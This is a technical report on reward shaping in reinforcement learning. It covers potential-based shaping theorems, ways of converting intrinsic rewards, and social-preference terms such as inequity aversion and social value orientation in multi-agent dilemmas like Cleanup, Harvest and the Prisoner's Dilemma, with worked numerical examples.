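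Klassen's slides prove the theorem from the equation that defines optimal values. The value Q*(s, a) of taking action a in state s equals the expected reward plus γ times the best value available in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s') on the right, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s', a') − Φ(s'))]

where E means the average over possible next states. This is the same equation for the shaped reward, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. In any given state, every action's value has fallen by the same Φ(s), so the best action is still the best.

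Episodes that end need more care, because γⁿΦ(sₙ) no longer shrinks to zero. Suppose an agent can leave by a left exit with reward 1 or a right exit with reward 0, and the designer has given the right exit a potential of 5 and every other state zero. With γ = 0.9, leaving by the right earns a shaping reward of 4.5 that no later step cancels, so the agent now prefers the wrong exit. Bahrpeyma gives the usual remedy of setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. In Harvest, where play stops at step 1,000 wherever the agents are, the potential would have to drop to zero at that step in every state.

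The theorem permits any potential, but a good one speeds up learning. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. Under the shaped reward, the best action in every state then has a value of zero and every worse action has a negative value, so the agent hardly needs to look ahead. Knowing the optimal values would make learning unnecessary, so in practice designers use an estimate. One of Klassen's examples is a grid where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Each step gives a reward of -1, and a reasonable potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

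### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a term does not have the potential-based form, there is some environment in which adding it makes a policy optimal that was suboptimal under the original reward. The same term may still do no harm in a particular environment. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it is the only other change that is safe in every environment.

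Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, adapt the proof to games by building an environment with three states. One player can go from the first state straight to the third, where everything stops, or make a detour through the second. The other players' moves have no effect. Let Δ be the extra bonus that the detour collects:

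Δ = F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, s₃) − F(s₁, s₃)

For a potential-based term with Φ(s₃) = 0, Δ is always zero. If Δ is not zero, suppose the direct route gives an extrinsic reward of Δ/2 and the detour gives none. When Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 under the original reward, but the detour is better by Δ/2 under the shaped reward.

For example, suppose every move earns a bonus of 1 and γ = 0.9. Without the bonus, the direct route has a return of 0.45 and the detour has a return of 0, so the player takes the direct route. The bonus adds 1 to the direct route and 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 to the detour, so Δ is 0.9. The returns become 1.45 for the direct route and 1.9 for the detour, and the player takes the detour.

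### Several learners

With several agents, the solutions to preserve are the Nash equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping preserves them, using the same cancellation. Fix the policies of every agent but one. In an equilibrium, that agent's return Jᵢ from its own policy πᵢ* is at least as high as from any alternative πᵢ:

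Jᵢ(πᵢ*, others) ≥ Jᵢ(πᵢ, others)

A potential-based term subtracts Φᵢ(s₀) from both sides of the inequality, so the inequality holds after shaping exactly when it held before. The argument applies to each agent separately, so the designer may shape one agent or all of them and give each a different potential. Lu and colleagues independently reached the same result through the equation for optimal values, and also proved that the potential-based form is necessary.

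The potential must depend only on the state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) stresses that the theorem fails if the added term depends on what the other agents do, as a reward for another agent's success does. The state may record what the others did earlier, so the condition is less restrictive than it sounds. But the added term must then subtract any bonus for being in such a state when the agent leaves it.

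In a deterministic environment, according to *ARMS*, a new reward also preserves the equilibria if it ranks every agent's possible trajectories in the same order as the old one. The reward need not be potential-based, because the proof uses the kind of further assumption that Ng and colleagues' converse allows for. However, the guarantee cannot extend to equilibria in which agents randomise. Against an opponent who tosses a coin, an action that yields 0 or 2 is worth 1 on average, which is less than an action that always yields 1.2. Raising the 2 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but makes the risky action worth 5. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it preserves the differences between returns as well as their order.

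### A potential as a first guess

Adding a potential-based reward has the same effect on learning as changing the learner's initial estimates. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares two Q-learners that go through the same experiences. One starts with all its estimates at zero and receives the shaping reward, while the other starts with its estimates for each state set to the potential Φ(s) and receives no shaping reward.

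Suppose both learners move from a state with potential 2 to one with potential 5 and earn an extrinsic reward of 1, with γ = 0.9. The shaped learner's error is 1 + (0.9 × 5 − 2) + 0 − 0 = 3.5, and the unshaped learner's is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 3.5. With a step size of 0.1, both estimates rise by 0.35, to 0.35 and 2.35. They still differ by 2, the potential of the first state, and by induction they differ by 2 after every later update.

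Within any state, the two learners therefore assign the same differences in value between actions. If they choose actions by those differences, as they do under the usual rules, they behave identically. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several agents by adding every agent's actions and rewards to the record of experience. The other agents face the same behaviour from either learner, so the whole group learns in the same way.

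This result affects how we should describe an added term. Suppose a designer writes a potential that favours clean rivers and calls it a love of cleanliness. A Q-learner treats it exactly like an optimistic first estimate of the reward clean rivers will bring, and experience can correct that estimate. The term works like a belief the agent starts with, and it has no lasting effect on what the agent is trying to obtain. Bahrpeyma notes that the equivalence does not automatically extend to neural networks, or to agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of their estimates.

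### The same equilibria, a different outcome

Potential-based shaping does not change a game's set of equilibria, but it can change which one the agents reach. Most games have several equilibria, and the one the agents reach depends on what they try first, which shaping changes. For a single agent that is guaranteed to learn an optimal policy, a poor potential only slows learning.

Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small coordination game for two agents, each with two actions, a and b. The first agent's opening move takes both agents either to a safe state, which leads to a reward of 9, or to a risky one, where they both move again. In the risky state, they get 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they choose different ones. The game has three equilibria: playing safe, taking the risk and both choosing a, and taking the risk and both choosing b. Taking the risk and failing to match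 is not an equilibrium, because the first agent would do better to play safe.

The researchers trained pairs of Q-learners for 100,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times. Without shaping, the agents ended at the best outcome 72 per cent of the time. One potential encouraged matching by assigning 5 to the start, 10 to the risky state and 15 to the state after a match. Agents shaped with this potential reached the best outcome every time. After 2,000 episodes, they were already more likely to reach it than the unshaped agents were at any point in training.

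Another potential assigned the value of 15 to the state after a mismatch instead. These agents all settled on the safe equilibrium, rather than on mismatching or the best outcome. They took about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for agents without shaping. The potential presumably made them mismatch often enough early on that the first agent learned to avoid the risky state.

The last group learned to mismatch after receiving rewards that were not potential-based: 5 for entering the start, 10 for the risky state and 30 for the state after a mismatch. Once the agents are in the risky state, a mismatch earns 30 − 10 = 20 and a match earns 10, and no later penalty cancels the 30. Mismatching is therefore an equilibrium of the modified game, although it is the worst outcome of the original.

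With the bad potential, the agents lost only one point in this game, because the safe equilibrium was worth almost as much as the best one. The theorem does not limit this loss. If the safe state had given a reward of 1, the theorem would still have held and the agents could have lost nine points.

Equilibrium selection can also produce cooperation. *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) uses the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 from the table earlier in this report, but its agents play repeatedly and remember the previous round. Repetition makes cooperation possible without any added reward. A strategy known as Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round, and otherwise defects. With γ = 0.9, two Pavlov players who always cooperate get 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 each. A player who defects once gets 4, then 1 in a round of mutual defection,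 then 3 in every later round, for a total of 4 + 0.9 + 24.3 = 29.2, which is less than 30. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator were 5 instead of 4, the total would be 30.2, and defecting once would be better than always cooperating.

It is also an equilibrium for both players to always defect, and ordinary learners may drift toward it. Babes and colleagues used the value of each state under Pavlov as the potential. Ignoring random exploration, this value is 30 after matching moves and 28 after mismatched ones, so the potential gives the agent a mild early preference for matching moves. They ran 1,000 trials of 40,000 rounds against an ordinary Q-learner. Shaping made cooperation more reliable but did not make a typical trial more rewarding. At the 25th percentile, the agent's average payoff over the last 5,000 rounds rose from 1.51 without shaping to 2.25 with it. The median barely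 changed, from 2.78 to 2.79, and the 75th percentile fell slightly.

Against an opponent that always cooperated, the shaped agent learned to defect and earned 3.97 a round, the same as an unshaped agent. Despite its name, "social reward shaping" gave the agent no lasting concern for the other player. If the opponent learned too slowly, the shaped agent also stopped leading and adapted to the opponent instead.

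### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want to revise a potential as they or the agents learn more. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the terms still cancel if the designer uses the potential in force at departure for the old state and the one in force at arrival for the new state:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s') − Φₜ(s)

Each state's potential is then added once and subtracted once, with the same value because both terms use the potential at the same moment, so the Nash equilibria stay the same. Unlike shaping with a fixed potential, shaping with a changing one is not equivalent to choosing the initial value estimates.

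*MARS-RA* (2026), a method for working out how much each agent contributes to a team, relies on this result. It converts the agents' contribution scores into potentials, which change as the scores do and are zero when an episode ends. The team can then use the scores to guide learning without making a high score a goal in itself.

Bahrpeyma describes how the guarantee can break in the many algorithms that store past transitions and learn from them again later. Suppose an agent passed through state B when B's potential was 5, and the designer has since raised it to 8. If the program recalculates the bonus for arriving at B but keeps the old penalty for leaving, the two no longer cancel. With γ = 0.9, the agent gets an extra 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 each time it replays that passage through B. Recalculating both with the current potential restores the cancellation, but the agent then learns from a series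 of different shaped rewards, and the theorem does not establish whether its learning will converge.

Neural networks raise a similar difficulty even when the potential is fixed. In theory, adding the same constant to every potential cannot matter, but Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which doing so measurably improved learning.

### Making intrinsic rewards safe

Curiosity bonuses and most other intrinsic terms are not potential-based. An agent with a bonus for surprising observations can get stuck watching a television that shows random images, because it can never learn to predict them. Reducing the bonus may fix this, but it also reduces any benefit the bonus provided.

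Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, convert such bonuses into potential-based form. The agent receives the bonuses until the last step of the episode, when the program deducts them all. To offset discounting, the program multiplies each deduction by 1/γ for every step since the bonus. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent receives a bonus of 1 at steps 0, 1 and 2. At the last step, step 3, the program deducts 1/0.729 + 1/0.81 + 1/0.9 ≈ 3.72. Discounted to step 0, the bonuses total 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and the deduction is 0.729 × 3.72 ≈ 2.71.

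The proof assumes that a bonus does not depend on what the agent does later. At any point in the episode, the agent then cannot change the repayment for bonuses it has already received, and its own repayment will cancel any later bonus, so the agent's best action is the same as it would be without the bonuses. Most curiosity terms satisfy this assumption, but empowerment does not, because it rewards an agent for being in states where its future actions have a large effect.

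A bonus that is fully deducted at the end of an episode can still encourage exploration, because the agent learns quickly that exploring brings a bonus and only slowly that the bonus is later cancelled, so it explores in the meantime. However, the large deduction can also teach the agent that states late in an episode are bad, and the goal is usually one of them. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a normalised version that subtracts the average bonus at each step, so that the final adjustment is zero on average.

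The main test was a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was largest for places the agent had visited least in the current episode. At the highest bonus setting, agents with the normalised version converged after 1.26 million training steps, and agents with the plain bonus after 6.07 million. Their final policies took an average of 51 and 62 steps, respectively, to reach the goal. Agents with no bonus never learned the task, and neither did agents with the unnormalised conversion. The theorem covers that conversion too, but it guarantees only that the best policy is still the best, and an agent may still fail to find it.

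At the lowest setting, the plain bonus did little harm, and agents trained with it converged sooner than agents trained with the normalised conversion (1.46 million steps versus 1.67 million). Agents with no bonus were the slowest to converge but found the shortest routes. The case for conversion is strongest when the bonus is large enough to distort behaviour.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), a follow-up from the same group, lets a designer subtract the bonuses throughout the episode instead of only at the end, provided every bonus has been subtracted in full by the last step. All the resulting reward terms are potential-based. If the program subtracts each bonus immediately, the agent has nothing to learn from. Bahrpeyma also describes a later method from the group that corrects the bonus at each step, using the agent's estimates of its extrinsic and intrinsic returns. This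 method lets the total bonus depend on the agent's actions, as long as the correction keeps worse actions from looking better than the best ones. On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that requires a lot of exploration, it kept the benefit of the bonus, while the methods that subtract the full bonus lost it.

### Potentials over what the agent has learned

Lidayan and colleagues argue that a bonus for gaining information should not be cancelled at the end of an episode, because what the agent has learned is still useful in the next one. They keep the potential-based form but let the potential depend on the agent's whole history, which is part of the state in their Bayes-adaptive formulation. They prove two results.

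One result concerns an outer algorithm that trains whole learning strategies. The shaped reward has the same best strategies as the original in every such problem if and only if the added term is potential-based over histories. In an experiment with two slot machines, rewarding the outer algorithm for each pull of whichever machine had paid out first led to strategies that stuck to that machine even when it was the bad one. When the number of such pulls was instead used as a potential, the outer algorithm found good strategies sooner than it did without shaping and still converged on the best.

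The other result covers an ordinary agent that learns over many episodes. If the potential never falls and has an upper limit, the best policy for the shaped reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best policy for the original reward. Within an episode, the shaping terms cancel except for the potential at the end. Since that potential eventually has little room left to rise, no policy can then gain much by raising it.

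In one example of this, an agent chooses among 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. It encourages exploration at first and has no effect once the agent has tried them all. But a bonus for varied behaviour made the agent keep switching between the rewarded lever and the others.

Mountain Car is a harder test because the car must first drive away from the goal to build up speed. When given a plain bonus for distance from the valley floor, the agent learned to avoid the goal, since reaching it would end the episode and the bonuses. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential neither helped nor hurt, possibly because the agent lost reward whenever it rolled back down the slope. The furthest distance reached so far, smoothed over time, worked best, and it never falls, so the agent loses no reward by rolling back.

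These results on histories and on converting intrinsic rewards all concern one agent. For several agents, the proofs cover potentials over states, whether fixed or changing over time. The result for full repayment would probably extend to several agents, since the added rewards cancel on every trajectory whatever the other agents do. The result for rising potentials is harder to extend because small remaining bonuses would leave the agents at a point where none could gain much by changing its policy, and in some games such a point is far from any true equilibrium.

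These methods also have a more basic problem when used for social terms. Suppose a designer penalises an agent in Cleanup for being ahead of the others and refunds the penalties at the end of the episode. The agent would have no lasting incentive to avoid getting ahead, and leaving the cleaning to others would earn it as much total reward as before.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with added terms

The single-round Prisoner's Dilemma shows the difference between a potential and a social preference. The game has one starting state and ends after both players move. Because the potential at the end is zero, a potential-based term adds −Φ(s₀) to every payoff. If Φ(s₀) is 2, the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 become 1, −2, 2 and −1. Under any choice of potential, defecting is still better by one point whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium.

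Inequity aversion subtracts from a player's payoff α times the amount by which the player is behind and β times the amount by which it is ahead. It does not change the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, because both players then receive the same amount. A lone defector is 4 ahead and receives 4 − 4β, while a lone cooperator is 4 behind and receives −4α.

If the other player cooperates, cooperating is better when 3 > 4 − 4β, which means β > 1/4. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns −4α, so defecting is better for any α ≥ 0. So when β > 1/4, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium and mutual defection remains one. The term removes greed, but not fear, as a reason to defect, and turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt.

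Which equilibrium learners reach then depends on how likely each thinks the other is to cooperate. Setting the expected payoffs of the two actions equal shows that cooperating is better when this probability is above

(1 + 4α) / (4α + 4β)

With α = β = 0.5 the threshold is 3/4, and there is also an equilibrium in which both players cooperate with this probability. With α = 0 and the same β, the threshold falls to 1/2. Resentment of being behind thus makes cooperation harder to reach in this game, because it makes being exploited worse. If the players met repeatedly, a potential could now help by steering them towards the cooperative equilibrium that inequity aversion has created.

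Adding w times the other player's payoff has a stronger effect. As the first section showed, any w above 1/3 makes cooperating better whatever the other player does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. There is a single threshold here because cooperating instead of defecting always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. In many other dilemmas, the payoff a player gives up by cooperating depends on what the other player does, so there would be two thresholds.

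The table gives one player's reward for each outcome under the four schemes.

| Reward | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic only | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Both defect |
| Potential-based, Φ(s₀) = 2 | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 | Both defect |
| Inequity aversion, α = β = 0.5 | 3 | −2 | 2 | 1 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
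| Half the other's payoff added | 4.5 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | Both cooperate |

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* works through the case w = 1, in which each player receives the sum of both payoffs. Both players then get the same reward: 6 each for mutual cooperation, 4 if only one cooperates and 2 for mutual defection. The paper calls the result "a different game with a different answer". Games with identical rewards are also easier to learn because they are Markov potential games, in which agents that each improve their own policy separately converge to a Nash equilibrium. The "potential" here is a single function that tracks what any agent gains by changing its policy, and is unrelated to Φ.

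A designer could build a potential from a social quantity. Let Φ be −0.05 times the gap between two agents' running totals of reward, with the totals included in the state. In the example from the previous section, the leading agent eats an apple and the gap grows from 3 to 3.925. The direct penalty is 0.196, while the potential-based term with γ = 0.99 is −0.99 × 0.196 + 0.15, or about −0.044. The potential-based term turns positive if the gap later closes. If both totals start at zero, these terms add up to zero over the episode, however unequal the agents' earnings were. No later term cancels the direct penalty, so it gives the agent a lasting reason to avoid being ahead.

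Social preferences are therefore reward shaping only in the broad sense. The guarantee in Ng and colleagues' theorem is useful to a designer who is satisfied with the game's solutions and wants agents to find them faster. In a social dilemma, the solutions themselves are the problem, and a term that preserved them all could at best help agents choose among them. The theorem also doesn't guarantee what effect a social preference will have, which can depend on its weight. With β at 0.2, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but with β at 0.3 the players can also settle on cooperation.

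## How do designers choose and tune terms built from other agents' rewards?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, designers can use simple algebra to find the weight at which inequity aversion makes cooperation an equilibrium. Cleanup and Harvest are too complicated for this calculation. For such games, designers borrow an idea from economics or psychology, write it as a formula, decide when agents should receive the added reward, and try different weights until the group does well. They also choose which agents receive the term, which can matter as much as the formula.

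### The agent's reward and the designer's measure of success

Trying out weights is a search, and Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined what such a search is looking for. They start from a learner A, a set of reward functions that A could learn from, a range of environments and a fitness function F. Let h be the history of everything that happens while A learns from the reward function r in one environment. F gives that history a score, and the optimal reward function is

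r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where E is the average over environments. The agent learns only from r, while the designer judges the result by F. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) states the same problem with F as the extrinsic reward that the agent collects over its whole lifetime.

Singh and colleagues found that other rewards can work better than the obvious choice for r, which is F itself. They simulated an animal that lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but the animal could not eat while it was thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one gave a hungry animal a reward of -0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and -0.01 if it was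 not, which amounts to a thirst penalty of 0.04. Only a narrow range of penalties around that figure beat the best reward based on fitness alone. With some other reward functions, the animal was free of thirst for much more of its life but ate too little.

Given enough time, the animal would have learned to drink without a thirst penalty, because drinking makes eating possible. The penalty helped because the animal's lifetime was short. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) makes the general point that an agent with too little memory, computation or training data may learn a better policy from a reward whose optimum differs from the task's. The best reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the task.

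Social dilemmas add a second reason for r and F to differ. An agent that cared only about its own apples would leave cleaning the river to others, even if it had unlimited time and memory. Here F has to measure how well the group does, so the designer must decide whether a good outcome means a high total, an even distribution or some mixture of the two. The best term for one agent also depends on the terms the designer gives the others, because those terms affect how the others learn to behave.

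### Three borrowed formulas

Hughes and colleagues argue against rewarding every agent with the group's total. Most changes in such a reward come from what other agents have done, so an agent can learn little from it about its own actions, and less as the group grows. An agent may also learn to do nothing while the others earn its reward, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. Designers usually keep each agent's own reward and add a social preference instead.

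A prosocial term adds a share of what the others earn:

Uᵢ = rᵢ + w · (average reward of the other agents)

The half-share of the other player's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma was a term of this kind. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, write the combined reward as s times the agent's own reward plus 1 − s times the other's, which is equivalent to giving the other's reward a weight of w = (1 − s)/s. They credit Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer with a proof that such rewards make learners more likely to reach the good equilibrium of a Stag Hunt.

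Inequity aversion comes from a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who used it to explain how people behave in laboratory games. Their model compares final payoffs, whereas Hughes and colleagues compare the fading totals e described earlier:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

N is the number of agents, and each sum runs over all agents except i. Hughes and colleagues call the α penalty envy and the β penalty guilt, but acknowledge that these are very simplified models of the two emotions.

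Social value orientation comes from social psychology. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turn the split between an agent's earnings and everyone else's into an angle and penalise the agent for any distance from a target angle:

θᵢ = arctan(average of the others' totals / eᵢ)

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w · |θ_target − θᵢ|

The angle is 0° if only the agent earns reward, 45° if it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if only the others earn reward. If an agent's total is 4 and every other agent's total is 1, its angle is about 14°, or 0.245 radians. With a target of 45° and w = 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × (0.785 − 0.245), or about 0.11. Inequity aversion with β = 0.05 would give a similar penalty of 0.15.

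An agent that is ahead can reduce either of these penalties by helping the others earn more or by earning less itself, whereas a prosocial agent gains nothing by earning less.

Designers also use the name "social value orientation" for a formula that behaves quite differently from McKee and colleagues' penalty. Mohamed and colleagues add cos φ times the agent's own total plus sin φ times the others' average, all multiplied by an overall weight. If the angle is 45° in both versions, the penalty is zero whenever everyone earns the same, however little that is. The weighted sum rises whenever anyone earns more, so it does not favour equality.

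### Guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested guilt and envy penalties separately in groups of five agents. In Cleanup, guilt raised the group's total return well above that of agents with no added term. Two of the five agents regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the rest had apples to eat. Envy brought no such improvement. In Harvest, envy helped a great deal even when only one agent had it, while guilt helped only a little even when all five did.

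The guilt and envy penalties change behaviour differently. In Cleanup, a guilty agent soon learns by trial and error that cleaning narrows its lead. An envious agent has a reason to fine those who are ahead, but fining them does not clean the river. In Harvest, guilt is a noisy signal of when to leave apples alone, because an agent's lead depends on a pattern of apples that changes quickly. An envious agent fines the others while they are eating too much, and they learn to hold back.

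A small model in the paper's supplement shows why guilt depends on what the rest of the group is doing. Suppose that, over a short period, defecting earns d and cooperating earns a smaller amount c, and that a fraction x of a large group cooperates. A defector earns d − c more than each cooperator, so guilt with weight k reduces its reward by k · x · (d − c). This penalty exceeds the gain from defecting, d − c, only if kx is greater than 1. With k = 2, more than half the group must already be cooperating. If everyone defects, nobody earns more than anyone else, so guilt has no effect at any weight.

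Hughes and colleagues found that guilt worked only if a large proportion of the group had it. They describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable" because a selfish agent can eat the apples that the others produce by cleaning. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) try to prevent exploitation by letting agents adjust how much reward they give away to each partner.

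Envy does not have this weakness, but every successful fine reduces the group's total return by the value of 51 apples. In Harvest, the envious groups' total return was therefore much lower than the value of the apples they ate. Hughes and colleagues compare this with laboratory experiments in which people also waste a lot of money punishing one another.

### When the penalty arrives

Hughes and colleagues also delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup and the envy penalty in Harvest, and the benefit disappeared in both games. A delay has far less effect on the total penalty an agent receives over an episode than on which actions the penalty follows. Penalties that arrive promptly therefore seem to help agents learn, as well as changing which actions are worth taking. Agents are bad at connecting defection with the harm it does much later, and an early penalty makes that connection unnecessary.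 The reward makes up for a learner's limits here, much as the thirst penalty did. A learner with perfect foresight might lose much less from the delay.

The fading totals count only past rewards, which creates a different timing problem. An agent that has just spent a long time at the river has a low total, even though it is about to have plenty of apples. Its neighbours are therefore penalised as if it were worse off than it is. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that this is why agents in their version of Cleanup stopped eating altogether when the penalty for being ahead was strong. Wei and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing agents' future returns.

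### What the weights amount to

In their search over weights, Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. These values are consistent with Fehr and Schmidt's claim that people mind being behind (α) more than being ahead (β), although a hundredfold difference is extreme. The β of 0.05 also looks small next to the 1/4 that the Prisoner's Dilemma requires.

It is less tiny than it looks, because the agent pays it again at every step for as long as the gap lasts. Suppose an agent is ahead of all the others and will stay ahead. If it eats one more apple, the gap grows by 1, and this extra gap then fades by a factor of 0.975 a step, the rate that Wang and colleagues used. With γ = 0.99, the penalties for that apple add up to

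0.05 × (1 + 0.965 + 0.965² + …) ≈ 1.44

The apple is worth only 1, so the agent does better to leave it. Any β above about 0.035 has this effect. If the totals faded by a factor of 0.95 instead, the agent would lose only 0.84 with the same β of 0.05, and it would eat the apple. A reported weight is therefore hard to interpret unless the designer also reports how quickly the totals fade.

The same kind of calculation explains why envious agents fire so readily. Suppose one rival's total is 10 higher than the agent's, and the other three are well behind. With α = 5, the agent loses 5/4 × 10 = 12.5 at every step. A successful fine lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and the rival's total by 50, so the 12.5 penalty stops immediately.

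### Mixed populations

Hughes and colleagues varied how many agents had a penalty, but gave all of those agents the same one. McKee and colleagues gave each agent a target angle, which could differ between agents. They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations, all agents had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°. In others, the targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°. They chose the weight w from preliminary runs with populations of 90° agents, in which 0.2 worked best for HarvestPatch and 0.1 for Cleanup.

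The table gives the average total return and an equality score, which is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.

| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
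| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

McKee and colleagues found that populations of pure altruists had high but very unequal returns. An agent with a target of 90° does best if the others earn everything, which is impossible for all agents at once. Most learned to do the work, while a few specialised in eating the apples. The median return, which a few high-earning agents cannot raise, was higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones (27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup).

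The evidence for McKee and colleagues' conclusion that diversity helps is weaker than these figures suggest. The best mixed populations had an average target of 75°, and there was no uniform population at 75° to compare them with. A target of 75° lets an agent keep some of what it earns, so uniform 75° populations might also have done well. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, mixed populations had slightly higher returns in both games, but both kinds did very poorly in Cleanup. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets was associated with a higher median return only in HarvestPatch, and only when the average target was high.

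The targets did affect how individual agents behaved. In one well-performing population for each game, agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river, were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch, and kept further away from other agents. They also set off to clean while apples were still in view.

### Agents with unequal opportunities

All these formulas treat a difference in earnings as a sign that someone is behaving selfishly. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness over Equality* that this fails when agents have different opportunities. In their example, two prisoners face the dilemma below, but an earlier conviction adds five years to the second prisoner's sentence whatever either prisoner does. Payoffs are negative years in prison, with the first prisoner's listed first.

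| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| First defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Suppose the first prisoner cooperates. The second gains 1 by defecting, receiving −5 instead of −6. Defecting also reduces the gap between their rewards from 5 to 2, so an envy term with weight α, though meant to promote cooperation, raises the gain from defecting to 1 + 3α.

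Demir and colleagues' remedy is to compare how well each agent is doing within its own range:

normalised total = (e − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far)

The same adjustment gives both prisoners 0.67 for mutual cooperation, so there is no longer a gap. If the second prisoner then defects, its adjusted payoff rises to 1 and the first prisoner's falls to 0. The second prisoner is now ahead, and guilt reduces its gain from defecting to 1 − β. Only the comparison uses the adjusted numbers, and the extrinsic rewards don't change. Demir and colleagues also multiply each agent's social term by its own factor, so that agents with more influence over the environment can have a stronger social term. Agents learn each other's normalised totals only from agents they can see, which may pass on older information about the rest.

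One test of the method used a version of Harvest with ten agents, half of which earned 1.5 per apple and half 0.5. Agents could temporarily remove one another with a beam. With ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners were penalised so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners ate the remaining apples. With ordinary social value orientation, both groups fired equally often, but the low earners aimed at the high earners because removing them narrowed the gap. With the adjusted terms, both groups harvested, the targeting stopped and the apples lasted longer. In Coins, a two-player game in which taking a coin of the other player's colour hurts that player, agents with the adjusted terms also learned sooner to leave each other's coins alone.

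A weakness of the adjustment is that it uses the range an agent has reached during the episode, not the range that was open to it. Suppose a cleaner's total has never risen above 2 and a free rider's has reached 20. If both are now at their highest point, both have a normalised total of 1, so neither guilt nor envy applies. Designers also have more to tune, because they must choose each agent's factor by hand according to the environment and the degree of inequality.

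### Altruism and fairness together

An equality penalty is zero when everyone is equally poor, and a prosocial term does not prevent one agent from doing all the work. Wei and colleagues therefore combine the two motives. Their paper carries the details of a 2022 conference but appeared online only in July 2026. For two agents with positive returns, the formula is

u = [s · R_self^ρ + (1 − s) · R_other^ρ]^(1/ρ)

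where each R is a discounted future return and s is the weight on the agent's own. This u takes the place of the return in the agent's updates, so the method is a social preference but does not add anything to the reward at each step. If ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted sum and ignores inequality. (Wei and colleagues say that this happens at ρ = 0, but that does not fit their formula.) The lower ρ is, the more an unequal outcome reduces u, and as ρ goes to minus infinity, only the smaller return counts.

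With s = 0.3, the value used in the paper, consider a total return of 20 to divide. If ρ = 1, an even split is worth 10 to the agent, but keeping 1 and leaving 19 to the other is worth 13.6, so the agent has a reason to sacrifice its own return. If ρ = 0.2, the even split is still worth 10, but the sacrifice is worth only about 9.3. The agent still gives more weight to the other's return than to its own, but it no longer does better by giving nearly everything away.

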